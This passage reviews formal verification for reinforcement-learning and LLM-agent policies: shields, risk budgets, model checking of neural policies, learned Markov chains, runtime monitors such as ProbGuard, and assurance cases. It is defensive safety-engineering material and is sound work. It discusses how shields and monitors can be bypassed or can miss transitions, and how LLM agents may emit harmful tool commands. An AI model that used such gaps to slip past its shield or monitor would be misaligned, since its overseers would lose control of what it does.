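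Computing one region for the whole model took more than an hour for three of their nine models. They therefore also divided the models into smaller parts, such as the rooms of a building, and computed a region for each part, starting with the parts that contain the goal. This worked for a model with 1.2 million states. Robots with shields never entered an unsafe state in ten runs per model, while robots without shields entered one in every model. But on the largest model, the better of the shielded planners averaged a return of only 540, compared with 1,008 without a shield.

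Dividing a model can make a shield more cautious. In one example, a robot must reach a cell two cells to the east, but each move covers one cell with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2. If it lands on the middle cell, its only safe move is back west, after which it can try again, so it eventually succeeds with probability one. But the middle cell belongs to the next room, so each room's region depends on the other's. The algorithm adds neither the starting cell nor the middle cell, because it would have to add the other one first.

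The planner also introduces a gap in the safety argument. It represents the belief by a sample of states, initially 10,000, and the shield checks only the sampled states. A sample of that size would miss a state with probability 1 in 100,000 about 90% of the time. Tracking the support exactly from the transition graph avoids this problem.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) apply a similar division to reinforcement learning. They compute a local shield for each part of the model and allow an action only if all the local shields do. For an Intercept model with 49,235 states, computing the local shields took 4,601 seconds, while computing a single shield exceeded the limit of 100,000 seconds. They describe the gain as two orders of magnitude, but the largest model for which they report a single shield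 has 10,368 states. The gain in number of states is therefore about fivefold where they report state counts for both methods.

Their theorem covers only avoidance, and it doesn't guarantee that any action remains allowed. If one part contains L and another contains R, the first local shield allows only the left door and the second only the right. A robot that doesn't know which state it is in has no allowed action, unless it can also listen. During training, 75% of runs reached the goal with local shields, compared with 90% with a single shield and 25% with none. After training, the rate was 95% with either kind of shield.

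### When every action carries some risk

If each attempt at the ramp has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in the pit, s0 is no longer in the winning region and a probability-one shield can't help. Many real systems are like this, and the usual solution is a shield that permits a small probability of failure.

The simplest such shield allows an action if some policy could still keep the risk from that point on within a limit. This test doesn't keep the agent's actual total risk within the limit. Suppose a robot chooses each day between a safe route and one with a 1% risk. With a limit of 1%, the risky route passes the test every morning, because the robot could take the safe route on all later days. If it takes the risky route every day, its total risk exceeds the limit from the second day on. A probability-one shield doesn't have this problem, because it allows no risk at all.

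*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this problem with a budget, the probability of failure that the agent is still allowed. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets can't exceed the current one, and each must be at least the lowest achievable risk from that state. A bad state therefore needs a budget of 1. If the robot starts with a budget of 0.01 and takes the risky route, its budget b for the next day must satisfy 0.01 × 1 + 0.99·b ≤ 0.01. So b is 0, and the robot has to take the safe route from then on.

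Every memoryless policy on the states with budgets provably keeps the total risk within the starting budget, and the best of these policies earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. With a budget of zero, this shield is almost the same as the original kind. With a positive budget, it needs the transition probabilities that affect safety, so it loses the main practical advantage of a probability-one shield.

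These probabilities can come from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample every action in a simulator, compute a confidence interval for each transition probability, and build a budget shield for the worst case within these intervals. The shield then keeps the risk within the limit with, for example, 95% confidence. They still have to know the graph or assume a minimum transition probability to rule out transitions that never appeared in the samples.

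In tests, shields built from single estimates instead of intervals often missed the required safety level when there were few samples. Shields built from intervals met it, but in a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were so wide when samples were scarce that no shield existed. Each measurement used only 15 episodes, which is too few to confirm that rare failures stay within the limit, so the evidence for that comes from the proof.

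An agent can also gather the data while it learns. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start with a known graph and unknown probabilities, and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. Their shield has no budget and allows an action if some policy could stay safe for the next 100 steps after it with probability at least 0.95. If no action passes, the shield allows the actions within one percentage point of the safest. At first, with no data, almost every action looks dangerous, and a strict shield would prevent the agent from learning otherwise. The agent therefore ignores the shield and acts at random in 5% of steps, which gives up some safety during training.

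The results show the drawbacks of these compromises. In a task with checkpoints near a gravity well, trained agents crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and 3.9% with the adaptive shield, but the average reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27. In an aircraft task, the shielded agents were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% that the shield was meant to allow.

A shield's safety also depends on how many steps it looks ahead. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe. A probability-one shield doesn't need a lookahead setting, because its region covers runs of any length. But a limit on steps is sometimes unavoidable. If a patrol robot faces a small risk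 on every round, its total risk approaches one over time, so no shield can keep that risk below a lower limit forever.

*ProSh* (2025) describes a shield that needs no model. It estimates risk with a critic, a function that the agent learns from experience, so the safety guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. The theoretical results focus on environments without randomness.

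## Checking a trained policy and building an assurance case

A shield restricts a controller while it learns and runs. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, an engineer can also verify the policy itself by checking the Markov chain it induces.

### The chain that a policy induces

The tool in *COOL-MC* (2022) builds this chain for neural network policies. It starts from the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds the possible next states to the chain, and does the same for each new state until none are left. Storm then checks the chain. The tool runs the network without analysing its weights, so the network can have any size or architecture.

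The chain contains only the states that the policy can reach, which may be a small part of the MDP. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) trains policies and checks them this way, partly because computing an optimal policy exactly becomes infeasible on larger models. It also measures how much the policy relies on each network input by removing the inputs one at a time and recomputing the probability of survival.

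The policy doesn't have to observe the whole state. In a later study of bridge maintenance, *COOL-MC* (2026), the network receives an observation while the checker uses the full state. The chain is still finite, so an algorithm can decide threshold questions about it. The undecidability results for POMDPs concern finding a policy rather than checking a given one. Policies with memory are harder to check because the chain's states must include the memory. A recurrent network that stores 64 numbers of 32 bits each has up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ memory states.

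### What randomisation does to the answer

Many reinforcement learning methods produce randomised policies. The network computes a score for each action, and the softmax function makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Every available action therefore has positive probability, so training can make a dangerous action rare but can't rule it out. The resulting Markov chain has the same possible transitions as the whole MDP, so the policy is safe with probability one only if every policy is.

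Suppose a trained robot at the foot of the ramp chooses "rush" with probability 0.001 and "try" otherwise. It ends up in the pit with probability 0.00001/0.1009, or about one in ten thousand. On an endless task, a risk like this would recur, so the robot would almost surely fail eventually.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) compares sampling from a trained policy with always taking its most probable action. It also checks the whole MDP to find the highest probability under any policy.

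| Event | Top action | Sampling | Any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the player gets across the road | 0.7 (123 states) | 0.7 (496 states) | 1 (496 states) |
| Crazy Climber: the player ever collides with an object | 0 (8,192 states) | 1 (40,960 states) | 1 (40,960 states) |
| Avoidance: the player collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states) | 0.84 (15,625 states) | 1 (15,625 states) |

In Crazy Climber, the same network never collides if it always takes its most probable action, but collides with probability one if it samples its actions. In Gross and Spieker's results, the sampled policy and the whole MDP have the same number of states, although they suggest that checking the whole model runs out of memory sooner. Building and checking the sampled chain for Crazy Climber took 1,313 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the whole MDP. An engineer can therefore answer a probability-one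 question about a softmax policy by searching the graph of the MDP, without running the network.

Always choosing the highest-scoring action removes "rush" if "try" scores higher, but it can cause failure in a policy that relies on randomness. The patrol robot, for example, needs either memory or randomness to meet its requirement.

Masking avoids both problems. It sets the probability of each action the shield blocks to zero and scales up the others. A fixed memoryless policy therefore remains fair and, with a reach-avoid shield, reaches the goal with probability one.

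### When there are too many states to list

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, check policies without listing every state. They group states by predicates, which are conditions such as x + y ≤ 1 that each state either meets or doesn't. Their models also let an adversary choose between several outcomes of an action. The method works as follows:

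1. Start with a single predicate that separates unsafe states from the rest.
2. For each group of states, use a solver to find out which actions the network picks somewhere in the group and which groups they may lead to.
3. Compute the highest probability of reaching an unsafe group. This is an upper bound on the true risk, because the grouped model allows everything that the real one does. If the bound is within the limit, the policy is safe.
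4. Otherwise, collect the most probable paths to an unsafe group and test whether they are real. If real paths from one starting state exceed the limit, the policy is unsafe. If not, add predicates that split the groups, and return to step 2.

A path in the grouped model may be impossible in the real one or require actions that the network never picks. Several paths can also be real individually but begin in different starting states, so their probabilities can't be added together. The method always stops because the state space is finite and can be split only a finite number of times. A variant narrows the risk to an interval instead of testing it against a single limit.

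The team tested this variant on 32 policies for three planning problems, in which blocks may drop onto a table, tiles may slip into unsafe positions, and a truck may lose packages. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. With 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each policy, the method determined the risk to within 0.05 for 16 policies. Ten of these had a risk of at least 0.95. The safest had a risk between 0.17 and 0.19, which the method took about two hours to establish. For each of the four truck policies, the method found only that the risk was between 0.1 and 1.

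None of the 32 policies is safe with probability one, since every lower bound on the probability of failure was at least 0.1. The team's earlier method, which treats chance as another adversary, is enough to check for safety with probability one, because that means safety on every possible run.

The number of paths often limits the method. For eight policies it had to collect more than 10,000 paths, and six of these runs hit the time or memory limit. Policies that filter out inapplicable actions before choosing were especially hard to verify, and the method did not finish on nine of 13. Such a filter is a kind of mask, so masking can make a policy easier to learn but harder to verify.

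Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of five probabilistic model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. Storm solved one of the problems, and the other four solved none. This is little evidence about the direct method, because the translation made the checkers compute the network neuron by neuron instead of running it from outside. Gross and Spieker's largest network had 1,024 neurons per layer, far more than any of these networks, but their largest model had only 40,960 states. Most other research on neural policies in probabilistic systems deals with continuous states, and much of it covers only a limited number of steps.

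### Training for a temporal requirement

Engineers would prefer to train a policy that meets the requirement in the first place. The usual method is to turn the LTL requirement into an automaton, form its product with the MDP, and define rewards on the product (Shao, 2025, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*). For the patrol robot, the reward could be 1 each time the automaton enters "done".

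Discounting can make such rewards favour the wrong policy. Suppose a robot at the foot of the ramp earns 1 for reaching g, discounted by γ for every step. As with the value functions used as certificates, the robot learns to rush unless γ is above about 0.9989. If each try succeeded with probability 0.001, γ would have to exceed 0.99999. For any fixed γ below one, "rush" scores higher if the success rate is low enough.

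A penalty for falling into the pit doesn't solve the problem in general. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 8 makes "try" better than "rush". But it also makes a robot in s1 wait forever, because jumping would earn about −3.5 on average, so its probability of reaching g drops from 0.5 to 0. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alur and colleagues proved in 2022 that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards preserves optimal policies, or even nearly optimal ones, in every MDP.

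For any finite MDP, a discount factor γ close enough to one works, because there are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies and the value of each approaches its probability of success as γ approaches one. But how close γ must be depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. Shao notes that existing methods with optimality guarantees leave it unclear how to choose such settings in practice, and that they need very many samples.

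Dropping the discount causes a different problem, because a learner that starts with a value of 1 for "wait" in s1 never corrects it, just as the upper values in interval iteration can get stuck at 1.

Some newer methods train one policy to follow requirements that it receives only after training. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) compares five such methods in simulated environments with wheeled robots, four-legged robots and robot arms. Such a policy induces a different Markov chain for every requirement, so checking it for one requirement doesn't cover the others.

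### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Suppose a robot must enter one of two rooms and can't leave afterwards. In the correct room, each step takes it to the goal with probability p, and in the other room it never reaches the goal. The best policy succeeds with probability one. A learner may take N sample steps before it has to choose a room.

If p is 1/(100·N), the learner has at most a 1% chance of seeing the goal. If it doesn't see the goal, its data look the same whichever room is correct. So in at least one of the two cases, its policy succeeds with probability at most 0.51 on average. This holds for every N, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. The same argument applies to safety if a pit replaces the goal.

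A learning algorithm with a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee finds a nearly optimal policy with high confidence after a limited number of samples. Palasamudram and colleagues credit Alur and colleagues (2022) and Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) with proving that such guarantees are impossible for general LTL requirements. They become possible if the learner knows a positive lower bound on the transition probabilities.

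In stage k, Palasamudram and colleagues' own algorithm uses 1/2ᵏ as a guess for this lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. It then takes enough samples that, if the guess is a valid bound, it returns a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

For the robot at the foot of the ramp, the smallest transition probability is 0.01, and "try" is better than "rush" by 0.01. From stage 7 on, 1/2ᵏ is below 0.01, so the assumption is true and only "try" is close enough to the best. The failure probabilities from stage 7 on add up to 1/64, so the algorithm returns "try" in all these stages with probability above 98%. In any finite MDP, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so the algorithm almost surely returns only optimal policies from some stage on.

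The algorithm's output doesn't show when it has reached that stage. If the risk of "rush" were one in a billion, the stage would be 30 instead of 7, and an engineer who didn't know the risk couldn't tell which it was. The theorem guarantees only that learning eventually succeeds, so it can't be used to certify the policy a robot has today.

### Language-model agents as Markov models

Researchers have also begun to check agents built on large language models, which choose their actions by generating text. A language model's output can depend on everything that has happened so far, so treating the agent as a Markov model needs justification.

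One option is to treat the whole interaction history as the state, as *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) does. The Markov property then holds by definition. But no state ever recurs, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so the direct method works only for very short tasks.

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) instead give the language model only a description of the current state. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always produces the same answer, and a parser turns the answer into an action. The resulting policy is memoryless and deterministic, so the direct method can check it.

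On a 4 by 4 Frozen Lake grid, four of five small open language models that run on an ordinary computer fell into the water with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a conventional reinforcement learning policy. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but it never reached the goal either, because it could reach only four cells and any path to the goal visits at least seven. Most of the time went to running the language models, and one needed over four hours for a chain of 17 states.

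A third approach learns the chain from records of the agent's behaviour. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) groups the agent's situations by predicates that experts choose, and counts the transitions between groups. A monitor then intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent again at these moments reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of task completion. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help with the grouping.

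If the groups leave out something important, the chain can give the wrong answer however much data there is. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Suppose it always comes back after exactly nine minutes. A chain fitted to its behavior that takes one step per minute and records only the stove and the robot's location would have the robot return with probability 1/9 each minute. In that chain, 31% of absences are too long and the robot almost surely breaks the rule eventually, although the real robot never does. Adding the elapsed time to the state fixes this.

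*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether a learned Markov chain fits the data. Its memory test checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one would improve predictions, and its timing test compares predicted and observed times to success. On 15 artificial datasets in which the previous state mattered, the memory test rejected every chain, but the timing test accepted them all. When the data came from Markov chains, the method predicted success rates at each deadline to within 0.053. The paper acknowledges that this accuracy doesn't show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

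Learned chains are especially unsuitable for probability-one questions. A chain estimated from raw counts gives probability zero to any transition missing from the data, including failures. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* avoids this by adding one to every count, but the resulting chain never succeeds with probability one, whatever the data. If an agent has left a state 100 times without failing, a chain with five such states gives it a failure probability of 1/107 there. Wang and colleagues add a small constant only to transitions that experts consider possible, so the experts' rules determine the transition graph.

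A probability-one claim is safest when it assumes nothing about the language model. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes predefined models in which the language model may make any choice. Allowing any choice makes a safety analysis only slightly more conservative, because plain sampling already gives every piece of text a positive probability, including every harmful command that the agent's tools accept. The tools and permissions around the language model must therefore ensure safety with probability one.

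### From a proof to an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has supported research on arguments that combine a formal model of the world, a specification and a verifier. For a probability-one proof, the argument needs four claims:

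- The model includes every possible transition.
- The formal requirement says what people mean.
- The checker is correct.
- The deployed controller is the one that was checked.

The proof gives a probability of one only if all four assumptions are true. If engineers have at most a 1% doubt about each, they have at most a 4% doubt that all four are true.

The checker is the easiest of these to support, because engineers can use verified checkers or certificates. Experts can review the requirement and inspect example runs that satisfy it. Mistral's result on Frozen Lake is the kind of case to look for, since a policy that does nothing useful can meet a pure safety requirement. Adding a reachability requirement would have exposed the problem.

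The model is a weaker point for learned systems. The 2022 *COOL-MC* paper allows the training environment to differ from the model that Storm checks, and assumes no formal relation between them. The model also has to include the errors that learned perception makes. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps a person put on a coat and uses neural networks to judge whether the person is all right. Its model includes the probability of each kind of misjudgement, which engineers can estimate from tests.

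Even if a network makes no errors in testing, the model must still include transitions for them, since no finite number of tests can rule them out. The errors may also be related. A robot that misjudges a person because of poor lighting may do so at every attempt, so a proof that it eventually succeeds may not hold even if the model has the right average error rate.

Engineers can test for transitions missing from the model. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) describes a search for the smallest disturbance that makes an agent violate a requirement. Finding none is some evidence of safety, but it doesn't prove that no such disturbance exists. Engineers can also compare every step of the deployed system with the transition graph. If a step isn't in the graph, the model is wrong, and they have to add the transition and repeat the proof.

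The deployed controller can also easily differ from the one that was checked, because small changes in software can change a learned policy. In Crazy Climber, switching from the policy's top action to sampling raised the probability of a collision from 0 to 1. A language model checked with a fixed seed may behave differently with another seed, and so may a network after further training or with its weights rounded to save memory. Engineers can record a cryptographic hash of the weights and settings, confirm it at deployment, and repeat the check after every change. The proof for a probability-one avoidance shield covers every policy that obeys the shield, so engineers don't have to repeat it when the network changes, but they still have to ensure that no command can bypass the shield.
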